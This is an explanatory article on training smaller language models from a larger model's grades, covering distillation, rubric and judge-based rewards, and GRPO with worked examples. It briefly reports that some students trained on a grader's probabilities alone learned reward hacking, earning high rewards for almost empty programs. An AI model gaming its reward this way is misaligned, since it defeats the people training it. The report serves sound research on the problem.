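# Training a Smaller AI Model on a Larger Model's Grades: How It Works, What It Needs and How Much It Can Copy

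## Four ways a larger model can teach a smaller one

A language model can improve by having a more capable model grade its answers. Researchers call the model in training the student and the more capable model the teacher. The student answers a large number of tasks, the teacher grades each answer, and a training procedure adjusts the student to produce well-graded answers more often. The training doesn't use the teacher's own answers to the tasks.

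People usually want a good small model because it costs less to run. *On-Policy Distillation*, a technical post from the AI company Thinking Machines, adds that small models can run on an organisation's own machines, which helps with privacy, and that with strong training they often beat larger general-purpose models in their own field. Grading is one of four ways a larger model can teach a smaller one. The other three give the student something to imitate, and most of grading's strengths and weaknesses come from that difference.

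### Tokens, probabilities and two kinds of training

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary, often of a hundred thousand entries or more. Given the text so far, it computes a score, called a logit, for every entry, and a formula called softmax converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one. The model then draws a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) gives an example in which Google's Gemini has to label a lukewarm remark about a restaurant as positive, negative or neutral. Gemini assigns probabilities of about 97.9% to "neutral", 0.8% to "positive" and 0.4% to "negative".

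Supervised fine-tuning takes an example response and, at each position, raises the probability that the model gives to the example's next token. The penalty, or loss, is −log p, where p is that probability. It is zero when p is one and grows as p shrinks.

In reinforcement learning, the student writes its own attempt (a rollout, which includes any tool use) instead of copying an example, and something outside the student returns a number, the reward. Training then makes the tokens of highly rewarded attempts more probable and those of poorly rewarded attempts less probable. The reward may come from a person, a program that checks the answer, or another language model serving as the grader. Training is on-policy when it uses the student's own current attempts, and off-policy when it uses text from another model or an older version of the student.

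### Copying the teacher's text or its probabilities

The simplest way to use a teacher is to have it answer a set of prompts and then fine-tune the student on the answers. Lambert's *Lecture 7*, from a course on this stage of training, shows how much these datasets have grown. Stanford's Alpaca dataset had 52,000 prompts and about 10 million tokens in 2023, while OpenThoughts 3 had 1.2 million prompts and about 10 billion tokens in 2025. The signal is dense because training corrects the student a little on every token.

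The student practises continuing the teacher's text but, once in use, has to continue its own. If it makes an early mistake that the teacher never makes, its training has not covered how to continue from there. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) cites a worst-case result from imitation learning. A learner with a small error rate ε on the expert's own path can accumulate a total error that grows with εT² over T steps, because one mistake can lead to errors at every later step. Doubling the length of the task can then quadruple the total error. Lambert treats this as more of an analogy than a theorem for language models, which seems right, but early mistakes can still lead to later ones.

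A written answer also leaves out much of what the teacher computed. In the restaurant example, the text contains only the word "neutral", while the probabilities also show that "positive" was more than twice as likely as "negative". *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) based a training method on this kind of information and named it distillation. In the paper's example, an image classifier may give a picture of a BMW only a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but that is still many times larger than the chance of its being a carrot. Such ratios, which a list of correct labels leaves out, show how the large model generalises.

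In their method, the student learns to match the teacher's whole distribution. If q(a) is the teacher's probability for option a and p(a) is the student's, the loss is −Σ q(a) log p(a), summed over all options, and it is smallest when p equals q for every option. The informative probabilities are often very small, so Hinton and colleagues divided both models' logits by a number called the temperature before applying softmax. This flattens the distributions and gives the small values more influence on the loss.

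On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors on the test set. A smaller network made 146 when trained in the ordinary way without any safeguard against overfitting, and 74 when it also had to match the large network's probabilities at a temperature of 20. This comparison somewhat overstates the method's benefit, because the small network had no other safeguard against overfitting. A second experiment provides stronger evidence. The student trained on data with every 3 removed, yet it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set after a correction to a single number in the network (its general bias against answering "3"). It had learned about 3s from the probabilities that the teacher gave for images of other digits.

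In 2015, Hinton and colleagues credited the idea of compressing a large model into a small one to Rich Caruana and collaborators, who had earlier trained a single small model to reproduce the logits of a large ensemble. For language models, the same procedure applies at every position in a text, with the vocabulary as the list of options. Copying written answers is a limiting case of this procedure. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that someone who has only the teacher's text must put all the weight of q on the token the teacher wrote, which reduces the loss to that of ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

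### Marking the student's own attempts

Richer targets don't fix the mismatch between the teacher's text and the student's. To fix that, the student has to write the training text itself. In on-policy distillation, the student writes an attempt, and the teacher computes, in a single pass, the probability it would have given each token. The score for a token is log q − log p, where q is the teacher's probability and p is the student's. If the student gave a token a probability of 50% and the teacher would have given it 5%, the score is about −2.3, and training makes the token less likely. If both models give the token the same probability, the score is zero.

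Thinking Machines illustrates this with a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan, where the right answer is zero because they melt. The student, a model with 4 billion parameters, calculated its answer as if the ice cubes would stay frozen. The teacher gave the heaviest penalties to the tokens that began the misleading lines of reasoning, and almost no penalty to the wrong final answer, which followed predictably from the text before it. This feedback therefore targets tokens close to where the mistake began, which neither a fixed answer nor a grade can do.

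The method depends on the teacher giving sound guidance even after the student has made a mistake. Song and Zheng report that in mathematics, a fixed teacher continues a student's text less accurately as that text gets longer. The student and teacher also normally have to divide text into the same tokens, which Lambert cites as one reason the method does well within a single laboratory's family of models.

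Grading requires less of the teacher, which only has to read the whole attempt and judge it. However the teacher reaches its judgment, the training procedure receives a single number. A pass-or-fail grade carries at most one bit of information and a ten-step scale at most 3.3 bits, whether the answer is fifty tokens long or fifty thousand. If the student gets a calculation wrong, the grade doesn't show whether it did the operations in the wrong order or made an arithmetic mistake. Thinking Machines compares learning from grades to learning chess by playing without a coach, where the only feedback is who won. It compares copying written answers to watching a grandmaster, whose games rarely reach the positions a novice gets into, and on-policy distillation to having each of the novice's own moves rated.

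| Teaching signal | Who writes the text | Signal in each response | Access to the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written answers | The teacher | One target token at every position | Text |
| Probabilities over fixed text | The teacher, or people | A distribution over the vocabulary at every position | Token probabilities |
| Probabilities on the student's attempts | The student | A score for every token, or a whole distribution | Token probabilities for text that the teacher did not write |
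| Grades | The student | One number for the whole attempt | Text |

### What a paid interface returns

The last column largely determines who can use which method. A developer that owns the teacher can compute any probability, and so can anyone using an open-weight model, whose parameters are free to download. Customers of the leading closed models have limited or no access to these probabilities. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers can request token probabilities only when the model's reasoning effort is set to "none", an option that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not support. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, which covers using Claude through OpenAI's software, lists the same request as ignored and the matching response field as always empty. On Google's developer forum, J_Kvt asked in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* whether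 the absence of these numbers was a bug, and was told that it is working as intended for all the 3.X models.

Even when Google offered the feature, it provided much less than the two probability methods need. Dong describes a limit of twenty alternatives per token, out of the whole vocabulary. The probabilities were also for text that Gemini had written, but on-policy distillation needs them for text that the student has written.

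That leaves text and grades. A customer can get a grade as text, by pasting in the student's answer and asking for a score. Models now often write out long reasoning before they answer, but Lambert notes that closed interfaces have stopped returning it, though Anthropic's can supply a summary. A student that copies the answers therefore misses the reasoning that produced them. This probably matters less for grades, because the teacher can reason about an attempt for as long as it needs to, and the score reflects that reasoning.

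### Where AI grades came from

Machine grading began as a substitute for human grading. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, a separate preference model learns to predict their choices, and its scores serve as the reward. This takes tens of thousands of human judgements. In *Constitutional AI*, a paper from Anthropic, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) replaced the human judgements of harmlessness with a language model's. They showed the model a conversation, two possible responses and a principle drawn at random from a list of sixteen, and asked which response was less harmful. The probabilities it gave to "A" and "B" became the label. They produced 182,831 harmlessness comparisons this way and kept 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, then trained a preference model on both sets and ran reinforcement learning against it. They named the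 approach reinforcement learning from AI feedback.

Human raters judged the resulting models less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than models trained on human labels alone. The comparison somewhat favoured the models trained with AI labels, because Bai and colleagues had told the raters to mark down evasive answers, whereas the older human labels had probably rewarded them. The result still showed that AI labels could replace human ones on this task, and their low cost was another strong reason to use them. Lambert estimates that a human preference judgement costs between one and ten dollars or more, and an AI judgement less than a cent.

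Constitutional AI aimed at self-improvement rather than having a large model teach a small one. The judge was a model of the same general kind as the student, and its judgements reached the student only through the preference model. Training on a larger model's grades keeps the central step, replacing a person's judgement with a language model's, but uses a stronger model as the judge.

### What counts as distillation

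Whether these methods count as distillation depends on the definition. In the narrow, technical sense used by Hinton and colleagues, distillation means training a student to match a teacher's output distribution. In the everyday sense, it means training a weaker model on any kind of output from a stronger one. The word has had narrower and broader uses from the start. *Distilling Model Knowledge* (2015), a thesis from the same year as Hinton and colleagues' paper, used it for any transfer of knowledge from a cumbersome model to a convenient one, and noted that this was broader than Hinton's usage.

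Training on the teacher's written answers just about counts as distillation in the narrow sense, because text sampled from the teacher is an estimate of its distribution, and a student trained on enough of it would end up matching that distribution. A matching loss is lowest when the student behaves exactly like the teacher, but a student trained on grades does best by writing whatever scores highest, even if the teacher would almost never write it. Two teachers with quite different styles would have the same effect on the student if they gave the same grades. Grades transfer the teacher's judgement of answers, so training on them is distillation only in the broad sense of training on any signal from a teacher.

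Researchers have not agreed on whether training on a teacher's grades counts as distillation. Thinking Machines treats it as plain reinforcement learning and contrasts it with distillation. *A Survey on Knowledge Distillation of Large Language Models* (2024) lists feedback as one of six ways to extract knowledge from a teacher. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) applies the term "on-policy distillation" to a setting without teacher probabilities, where the student's attempts are rewarded according to a rubric, a list of criteria for the task. Song and Zheng include such methods in their survey, but note that these methods supply a reward for the whole response and do not reconstruct a target for each token.

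The word "distillation" has also become politically charged, because companies accuse one another of doing it without permission. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation*, a brief from an industry body, defines distillation as training on another model's outputs. Its list of methods includes "autograding", which aims to extract the grader's written reasoning as well as its score. In *The distillation panic*, an essay in his newsletter Interconnects, Lambert accepts a definition broad enough to cover checking answers for reinforcement learning, so he objects to the phrase "distillation attacks". He would call the offending conduct jailbreaking or abuse, so that an ordinary technique does not take the blame. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* notes that a bill before the US House of Representatives uses "Model Extraction Attacks" instead. A ban on distillation in the broad sense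 would apply to a developer that had bought only grades, while a ban in the strictest technical sense could miss one that had copied a million answers.

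## How a large model turns a response into a grade

The training program joins the task, the student's response and some instructions into one block of text. It may add a reference answer (a trusted solution to the same task) or a rubric. The grader reads this text and usually writes some reasoning followed by a verdict. The program finds the verdict, converts it into a number, typically between 0 and 1, and records it as the reward for the response. It then usually discards the reasoning, as *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) points out.

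### Scores out of ten and comparisons

The simplest instruction is to score the response from 1 to 10. This takes one call per response and no preparation, but it doesn't define what a 6 means, so the grader has to decide for each response which qualities matter and how much. If it gives a 7 to every competent response, training can't favour the better ones.

A grader that compares two responses to the same task doesn't need a scale, because it only has to pick the better one. The program compares each response with all the others in its group and grades it by the share it beats. In a group of eight, a response that beats five of the other seven gets 5/7, or 0.71. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) trained a model with 4 billion parameters to write short fiction this way, using a frozen copy of the untrained student as the grader. The trained model's stories beat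 the original model's 73.9% of the time. With absolute scores instead of comparisons, that fell to 55.7%.

The same change made little difference on health questions, where the student improved by 14.6% with comparisons and 13.4% without. Motwani and colleagues argue that an absolute score already works well there because health criteria, such as whether a response lists all the side effects of a treatment, have fairly definite answers. Whether a story has a clear plot is more a matter of taste.

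The number of comparisons grows quickly with the size of the group, because n attempts form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Eight attempts need 28 comparisons and sixteen need 120, though a tournament could reduce this. Comparisons also only rank attempts within a group, so the best of eight bad stories still gets a high reward, and the average reward stays at one half however good the student becomes.

### Adding up a rubric

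A rubric replaces one large judgement with several small ones. Each criterion has a weight, the grader decides whether the response meets it, and the program calculates:

reward = sum of the weights of the criteria met ÷ sum of all the weights

Suppose the task is a medical question and the rubric has three criteria. The response should name the right diagnosis (A, weight 5), recommend the test that would confirm it (B, weight 3) and use plain language (C, weight 2). The student makes eight attempts:

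| Attempts | Criteria met | Calculation | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | C only | 2 ÷ 10 | 0.2 |
| Four | A only | 5 ÷ 10 | 0.5 |
| Two | A and B | (5 + 3) ÷ 10 | 0.8 |

None of the eight attempts meets every criterion, so an all-or-nothing check would have given them all zero. The rubric separates them into three levels, but it still loses information. An attempt that met B and C but got the diagnosis wrong would score 0.5, the same as one that got only the diagnosis right.

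*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes a question about how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with dangerously acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. The two most heavily weighted criteria require the response to apply the standard formula, which gives 780 milliequivalents, and then to recommend only about 150, because correcting the acidity too fast is risky. The rubric contains the safe dose, so the grader doesn't have to work it out.

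The student, Qwen2.5-7B, is an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters. It trained on about 20,000 medical prompts and, in a separate run, about 20,000 science prompts. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics and its o3-mini wrote the science ones. Both worked from reference answers and were instructed to write 7 to 20 criteria per prompt. The student wrote sixteen responses to each prompt, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini graded them. In one version, the grader checked each criterion separately and the program applied the formula. In another, the grader saw the whole rubric and gave a single score from 1 to 10.

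The single score with the rubric in view worked best. Compared with a plain 1-to-10 score, it raised results by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and by 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. A fixed list of generic criteria, such as "response is concise", did worse than rubrics written for each prompt. GPT-4o-mini graded both the training and the HealthBench test, so part of the 31% may come from the student learning that grader's preferences. The 7% is better evidence of a real improvement because the multiple-choice questions have fixed answers.

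The plain score was also a weak baseline. In a smaller experiment, Gunjal and colleagues trained on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others:

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on expert answers | 20.4% |
| 1-to-10 score | 23.9% |
| 1-to-10 score with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physician-written rubric | 34.8% |
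| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

Showing the grader a good answer produced most of the improvement, and turning that answer into a rubric added about four points. The weights given to the rubric's criteria hardly mattered. In a further test, the result was 38.8% without labels marking criteria as essential, important or optional, and 37.2% with them.

### Who writes the rubric

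Writing rubrics by hand is slow. In *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), two annotators separately wrote two to ten yes-or-no criteria for each task without seeing any responses, and a senior reviewer merged their lists. Many useful criteria aren't stated in the task. A walking tour for elderly visitors, for instance, needs rest breaks and accessible routes. Few developers could write rubrics this way for 20,000 prompts, so a model often writes them.

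How much worse a model's rubrics are than human ones depends on what the model has to work from. For RubricBench, Zhang and colleagues had models choose the better of two responses in 1,147 pairs, and the models were 27 percentage points more accurate with human rubrics than with their own. The researchers had selected hard pairs, including many in which the worse response was longer or better formatted, so the gap may be smaller on ordinary tasks. Gunjal and colleagues found no such gap. Their student model scored 35.9% with model-written rubrics and 34.8% with physicians' rubrics, probably because their rubric writer, o3-mini, had a reference answer, while the models in RubricBench had only the task. When o3-mini wrote rubrics without reference answers, the student's score dropped to 32.4%.

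Models also leave things out when they write standards. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, found that models were much better at deciding whether a given item belonged on a list of acceptable answers than at writing the list. Reviewing the list doesn't help much, because a reviewer has to think of a missing entry to notice its absence. Models reviewing such lists detected wrongly added entries six to seven times as often as missing ones. The same models were good at judging programs, yet the tests they wrote accepted only 19–42% of correct programs, often because the models had invented requirements. The models wrote these standards without reasoning first. Reasoning closed the gap between judging and listing where a simple rule defined the right answers, but it didn't reliably fix the program tests.

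Developers can give the model that writes the rubric more information. In *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, one model writes each rubric by contrasting several teacher answers with the student's current attempts, so the criteria target what the student is still missing. Another model then applies the rubric. Expert guidance also helps. On three finance benchmarks, the guided rubrics in *FinAutoRubric* (2026) matched between 41% and 81% of the experts' criteria, while rubrics that a model generated directly matched between 33% and 46%.

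### The probability of "yes"

Grading can also be very quick. Shen, Tu and Wang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge*, show the grader a maths question and the student's response, ask whether the response is correct, and require the answer "Yes" or "No". The program doesn't wait for a written verdict. It reads the probabilities that the grader assigns to the two words as its next token and calculates:

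u = (log p(Yes) − log p(No)) ÷ τ

reward = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−u)), or zero if this is below a threshold

With the temperature τ at 1, the formula reduces to p(Yes) ÷ (p(Yes) + p(No)). If the grader gives "Yes" 60% and "No" 30%, the reward is 0.67. If the percentages are swapped, the result is 0.33, which is below the 0.35 threshold used for school maths, so the reward is zero. A lower temperature moves rewards closer to 0 or 1. At τ = 0.5, for example, the 0.67 becomes 0.8. The grader has to answer without writing out any reasoning, and the developer needs access to its token probabilities, which in practice favours open-weight graders.

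Before training, Shen and colleagues tested how well this signal and several others distinguished correct work from incorrect work. They took 200 questions from each of two sets of school maths problems, GSM8K and SVAMP, and collected one correct and one incorrect attempt by the student at each. A signal succeeded if it gave the correct attempt the higher reward, so guessing would score about 50%. In every row but the last, the grader was Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters.

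| Signal | GSM8K | SVAMP | Seconds for GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "yes" | 88.0% | 93.0% | 49 |
| 1-to-10 score with a reference answer | 86.5% | 87.5% | 360 |
| 1-to-10 score with a general rubric | 74.5% | 82.0% | 152 |
| Average probability of the student's tokens | 81.5% | 79.0% | 93 |
| Classifier trained to spot correct GSM8K solutions | 87.5% | 80.5% | 56 |

The single token was the fastest and most accurate signal, even though the 1-to-10 grader in the second row could see a reference answer. The test put whole-number scores at a disadvantage because it counted ties as failures. It is also weak evidence about rubrics in general, since GPT-5.6 wrote one rubric for all the school maths questions instead of one for each. A newer grader, Qwen3.5-9B, reached 94.9% with the single token and 95.0% with a reference answer on 78 problems from the AIME, a competition for strong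 American high-school students.

The point of such a signal is that it works on questions without known answers. Shen and colleagues had 7,356 GSM8K training questions with answers and about 385,000 similar questions, written by GPT-4, whose answers they set aside. The students solved each problem by writing a short Python program. Where the answer was known, the reward came from running the program and checking its output. Where it wasn't, the grader read the program without running it. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K's test questions:

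| Student's parameters | Answer checks only | With the probability of "yes" | With the classifier as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 30.48% | 35.10% | 40.11% |
| 350 million | 26.91% | 31.01% | 31.31% |
| 6.7 billion | 69.1% | 70.4% | Not tried |

The smallest students clearly gained. The 350-million-parameter student reached 37.00% when the unlabelled questions came from GSM-Plus, a smaller, expert-reviewed set. But GSM-Plus consists of altered versions of GSM8K's test questions, so this result probably overstates how well the method works elsewhere. The largest student gained 1.3 points, which is about 17 of the 1,319 test questions and could be chance. Its gain shrank to 0.3 points when each model's answer was the majority vote over 100 attempts. The grader was also barely larger than this student.

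Most of the benefit seems to come from the extra questions rather than from better grades. When the smallest student trained on the original GSM8K questions with only the grader's probabilities, it scored 29.19%, slightly below the 30.48% from checking answers. Training on the 385,000 extra questions with the grader's probabilities alone raised its score to 33.13%. Checking against GPT-4's answers to those questions raised it to 36.01%, though GPT-4 was a much larger teacher than the 8-billion-parameter grader. Grades are therefore most useful when there are no good answers to check against.

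The method also worked on harder problems. A newer student with 0.6 billion parameters averaged 9.2% on the 2024 AIME before training, 10.7% after training with answer checks, and 16.7% after training with both answer checks and the grader's probabilities. Answer checks also helped prevent reward hacking, since some students trained on the grader's probabilities alone learned to collect high rewards for almost empty programs.

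### A grade for resembling the teacher

A student can even earn grades from a teacher that never reads its work. Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, collected GPT-5-Chat's responses to 200,000 prompts and trained another model, called a discriminator, to tell them apart from the student's responses. The discriminator starts as a copy of the student with an extra output that gives any response a single score, D. For each prompt, its loss is:

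−log σ(D(teacher's response) − D(student's response))

Here σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss is 0.69 if both responses get the same score and 0.13 if the teacher's scores two points higher. The student's reward is the discriminator's score for its response, so it does best by writing responses that the discriminator mistakes for the teacher's. The student and the discriminator both keep training, and the discriminator has to detect subtler differences as the student gets closer to the teacher. A discriminator that was frozen instead soon became easy to fool.

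GPT-4o graded the results. A student with 3 billion parameters rose from 45.8 to 48.9, while ordinary fine-tuning on the same teacher responses raised it to 47.5. A student with 14 billion parameters reached 52.1, just above the 51.7 of its teacher, GPT-5-Chat. But that student had scored 50.0 before any distillation, so the test barely separates the two models, and the result doesn't show that the student caught up with GPT-5-Chat in general. The advantage over fine-tuning is more convincing because it appeared for all five students and human raters mostly agreed with it.

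This kind of grade measures how closely a response resembles the teacher's, so a student can raise its grade by picking up the teacher's habits and errors too. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) shows that the grade also depends on which student responses were used to train the discriminator. If the student starts out obviously worse than the teacher, the discriminator can easily tell their responses apart, and its scores don't show the student how to improve. *Distillation without the dark*, a replication by the AI infrastructure company Baseten with GPT-5.2 as the teacher, describes the remedy of first fine-tuning the student on the teacher's responses while the discriminator learns to tell the two apart.

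### Why checking can be easier than doing

Every other form of grade relies on the grader recognising good work, which is often easier than producing it because the grader only has to assess one response, while the writer has to find a good one among a vast number of possibilities. Motwani and colleagues call this difference the generation-verification gap. They have a model choose the best of N of its own attempts, and measure the gap as the average quality of its choices minus the average quality of a single attempt. In their fiction experiments, GPT-5.2 preferred the chosen stories more than half the time even when N was two, and the advantage grew with N and with the size of the model.

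Shen and colleagues made a similar comparison. When Qwen3-8B had to answer the 385,000 extra questions without reasoning, only 49% of its answers matched the existing ones. Its verdicts on other models' solutions, also given without reasoning, were more useful for training. The smallest student reached 28.89% when it trained on Qwen3-8B's answers and 33.13% when it trained on its verdicts.

*Hard2Verify* (2025) found the same pattern in difficult, open-ended mathematics. Models judged the steps in their own solutions correctly more often than they wrote them correctly. A model that approved every step would score the same on both measures, so the higher judging score shows that the models caught some of their own errors.

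Checking an answer is not always easier than producing one. To check a date or the name of a drug, for example, a grader usually has to know it already. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that checking improved results less on factual recall than on logic and mathematics. Checking also helped less when a model checked its own work or that of closely related models, which is a reason to choose a grader from a different model family.

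Long proofs are also hard to grade because a single false step is easy to miss in pages of plausible argument. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) reports that GPT-5 graded 48 proofs of two hard olympiad problems, all written by a much weaker model and all containing critical errors, and passed seven. In *QEDBENCH* (2026), a student model claimed to construct a shape that a known theorem rules out. Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, as the grader, cited the theorem but still gave half marks. Newer models are far better at mathematics, but even a small rate of false passes matters when correct work is rare. If one attempt in a hundred is right and the grader passes seven in 48 of the wrong ones, only about one in fifteen passed attempts will be correct.

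### What a written critique adds

A grader that explains its verdict produces much more information than the training program normally keeps. Unlike a bare score, a critique can include the faulty step, the requirement that the response broke or a suggested correction. Some critiques contain more information than others. *Critique-GRPO* (2025) distinguishes between a bare statement that the solution is wrong, that statement with the right answer, and a step-by-step evaluation.

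*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a student could learn from this extra information and then do without it. The student had 8 billion parameters and the critic had 235 billion. In one method, the student reads the critique and writes a second attempt. Training then makes the student more likely to produce the better second attempts when given only the original task. In the other method, the student also learns to predict what the critic will write.

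The untrained student solved 5.8% of logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. Training on scores alone raised this to 37.3%, and the two methods that used critiques raised it to 80.2% and 88.0%. Simply adding the critique to the conversation and rewarding both attempts gave 35.2%, because the student learned to use critiques without getting better at first attempts. The first of the two critique methods did much worse when Song and colleagues replaced the critique with a sentence stating only whether the answer was correct. The gains were smaller in competition mathematics, where accuracy on a standard set of 500 problems rose from 52.6% with scores alone to 54.8% and 56.7% with critiques.

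## How grades change the smaller model, and why it takes so many attempts

Training adjusts the student's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how likely it is to write each token. Supervised fine-tuning adjusts them to make an example's tokens more likely. Policy-gradient methods, the main kind of reinforcement learning for language models, do the same with the student's own attempts, but multiply each adjustment by a number that depends on the grade:

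change in parameters ∝ A × (sum of ∇ log p over the attempt's tokens)

Here p is the probability that the student gave to a token, and ∇ log p is the direction of parameter change that raises log p fastest. The multiplier A, called the advantage, is the only part of the update that carries information from the grader. The update makes the attempt's tokens more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative.

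A can be the reward itself, but training works better if A is the reward minus a baseline, which is an estimate of what the student usually scores on that task. Attempts that score above the baseline then become more likely, and those that score below it become less likely. Without the baseline, a reward between 0 and 1 would never make A negative, so any attempt that earned a reward above 0 would become more likely. Better attempts would get larger increases and eventually dominate, but the updates would be very noisy.

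An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), gets its baseline from a second model that learns to predict the reward. This model is usually about as large as the student, so it takes a lot of memory and computation. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which has the student attempt the same task several times and uses their average reward as the baseline. According to Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), GRPO avoids the second model but often needs far more attempts per task, because it values each attempt only relative to the others.

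### One group of attempts, step by step

The medical question from the section on grading shows how this works. The student made eight attempts, and the rubric gave two of them 0.2, four of them 0.5 and two of them 0.8. The program calculates:

mean = 4.0 ÷ 8 = 0.5

standard deviation = √(0.36 ÷ 8) ≈ 0.212

advantage = (reward − mean) ÷ standard deviation

| Attempts | Reward | Reward − mean | Advantage | Effect on their tokens |
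|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 0.2 | −0.3 | −1.41 | Less likely |
| Four | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | None |
| Two | 0.8 | +0.3 | +1.41 | More likely |

Half of the attempts therefore affect the update only through the average. All four named the right diagnosis, which earns half the marks, but that only matches the student's average score, so the update doesn't reinforce it. The two best attempts also recommended the test that would confirm the diagnosis, and training makes that recommendation more common. Once nearly every attempt includes it, it will no longer earn an advantage either.

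Dividing by the standard deviation puts every task on the same scale. If the grader had marked out of 100 instead of 1, the advantages would be identical.

### Limiting each update

GRPO also limits how far the student can move. For each token, it calculates:

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A) − βD

It averages this over the tokens of each attempt, then over the group, and adjusts the parameters to raise the result.

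The ratio ρ is the student's current probability for the token divided by its probability when the student wrote it. The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Suppose ε is 0.2, a common setting, and the student gave a token a probability of 10% in an attempt that turned out well. The update pushes that probability up, but the push stops at 12%. If the attempt turned out badly, the update pushes the probability down, and the push stops at 8%. Because the formula takes the minimum of the two terms, clipping never blocks a correction. If the probability of a token from a good attempt has fallen to 5%, the full push to raise it still applies.

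Clipping matters when a program makes several updates from one batch of attempts, because each update moves the student further from the version that wrote the attempts. *DeepSeekMath* made only one update per batch, so ρ started at 1 and clipping had essentially no effect.

The last term, βD, is a penalty for drifting from a reference model, usually the student as it was before the run. If r is the reference model's probability for the token divided by the student's, then D = r − log r − 1. D is zero when both models give the token the same probability. If the student gives a token 20% and the reference model gives it 10%, D is about 0.19. The penalty makes the student less likely to drift from normal writing into odd text that happens to score well. *DeepSeekMath* set β to 0.04, while some newer experiments, including those in *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026), set it to zero.

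With 64 attempts per question, GRPO raised *DeepSeekMath*'s 7-billion-parameter student from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems. A model trained for scoring supplied the rewards. *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues, 2026) instead ran GRPO with a language model, GPT-4o-mini, grading against rubrics. The students wrote 16 attempts per prompt in each of five passes through the data, so every prompt needed 80 calls to the grader. The total was about 1.0 million calls for 12,519 medical prompts and 1.6 million for 19,806 science prompts. Across four small students, the average gain was 5.9 percentage points in medicine and 4.5 in science. A different and stronger grader, GPT-5.4, scored the tests, so the students had learned more than how to score well with GPT-4o-mini.

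### Groups with equal grades

If all the attempts in a group get the same grade, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing, apart from any drift penalty. For pass-or-fail grades, a student with success rate p produces such a group of G attempts with probability:

pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ

| Success rate | 8 attempts | 16 attempts | 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.2% | 98.4% | 93.8% |
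| 1% | 92.3% | 85.1% | 52.6% |
| 10% | 43.0% | 18.5% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.8% | 0.003% | Almost none |

The formula is symmetrical, so a student that succeeds 99% of the time wastes as many groups as one that succeeds 1% of the time. With sixteen attempts per group, about 85% of groups are useless at either rate. When only one of the sixteen attempts succeeds, GRPO gives it a large advantage of +3.87 and gives each of the fifteen failures −0.26.

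Real runs also waste many attempts on groups with equal grades. In *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO*, Koyluoglu (2026) had a model with 1.7 billion parameters attempt 37,970 maths problems eight times each before training. It got all eight attempts right or all eight wrong on 51.4% of the problems. *EP-GRPO* (2026) reports a run on MATH with groups of eight, in which 58.8% of the training steps produced equal grades and wasted more than 46 million tokens. The share rose from 53.6% early in the run to 61.8% late in it.

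One remedy is to discard these groups and generate more until the batch is full, as *DAPO* (2025) does, but the discarded attempts still use compute. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) calculates that getting at least one success and one failure takes 1 ÷ (p(1 − p)) − 1 attempts on average, where p is the success rate. That is three attempts at a 50% success rate and about 100 at 1%.

Choosing better tasks in advance takes fewer attempts. Koyluoglu sorted the problems by how often the untrained student had solved them, kept a running estimate of which difficulty levels produced mixed grades, and drew mostly from those. This raised the best gain from training from 4.1 to 5.4 percentage points without extra attempts. *DAPO*'s method needed about twice as many attempts to reach the same accuracy. The ideal task is one the student solves about half the time, but by Koyluoglu's formula,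 a group of eight attempts with one success still produces about two-thirds of the total push of a group with four.

Rubrics help because they give partial credit. *ARBOR* (2026), which trained agents to search for information, found that adding rubric scores separated the attempts in 32–42% of the groups whose attempts had all tied on outcome alone. The effect was greatest in groups where every attempt had failed.

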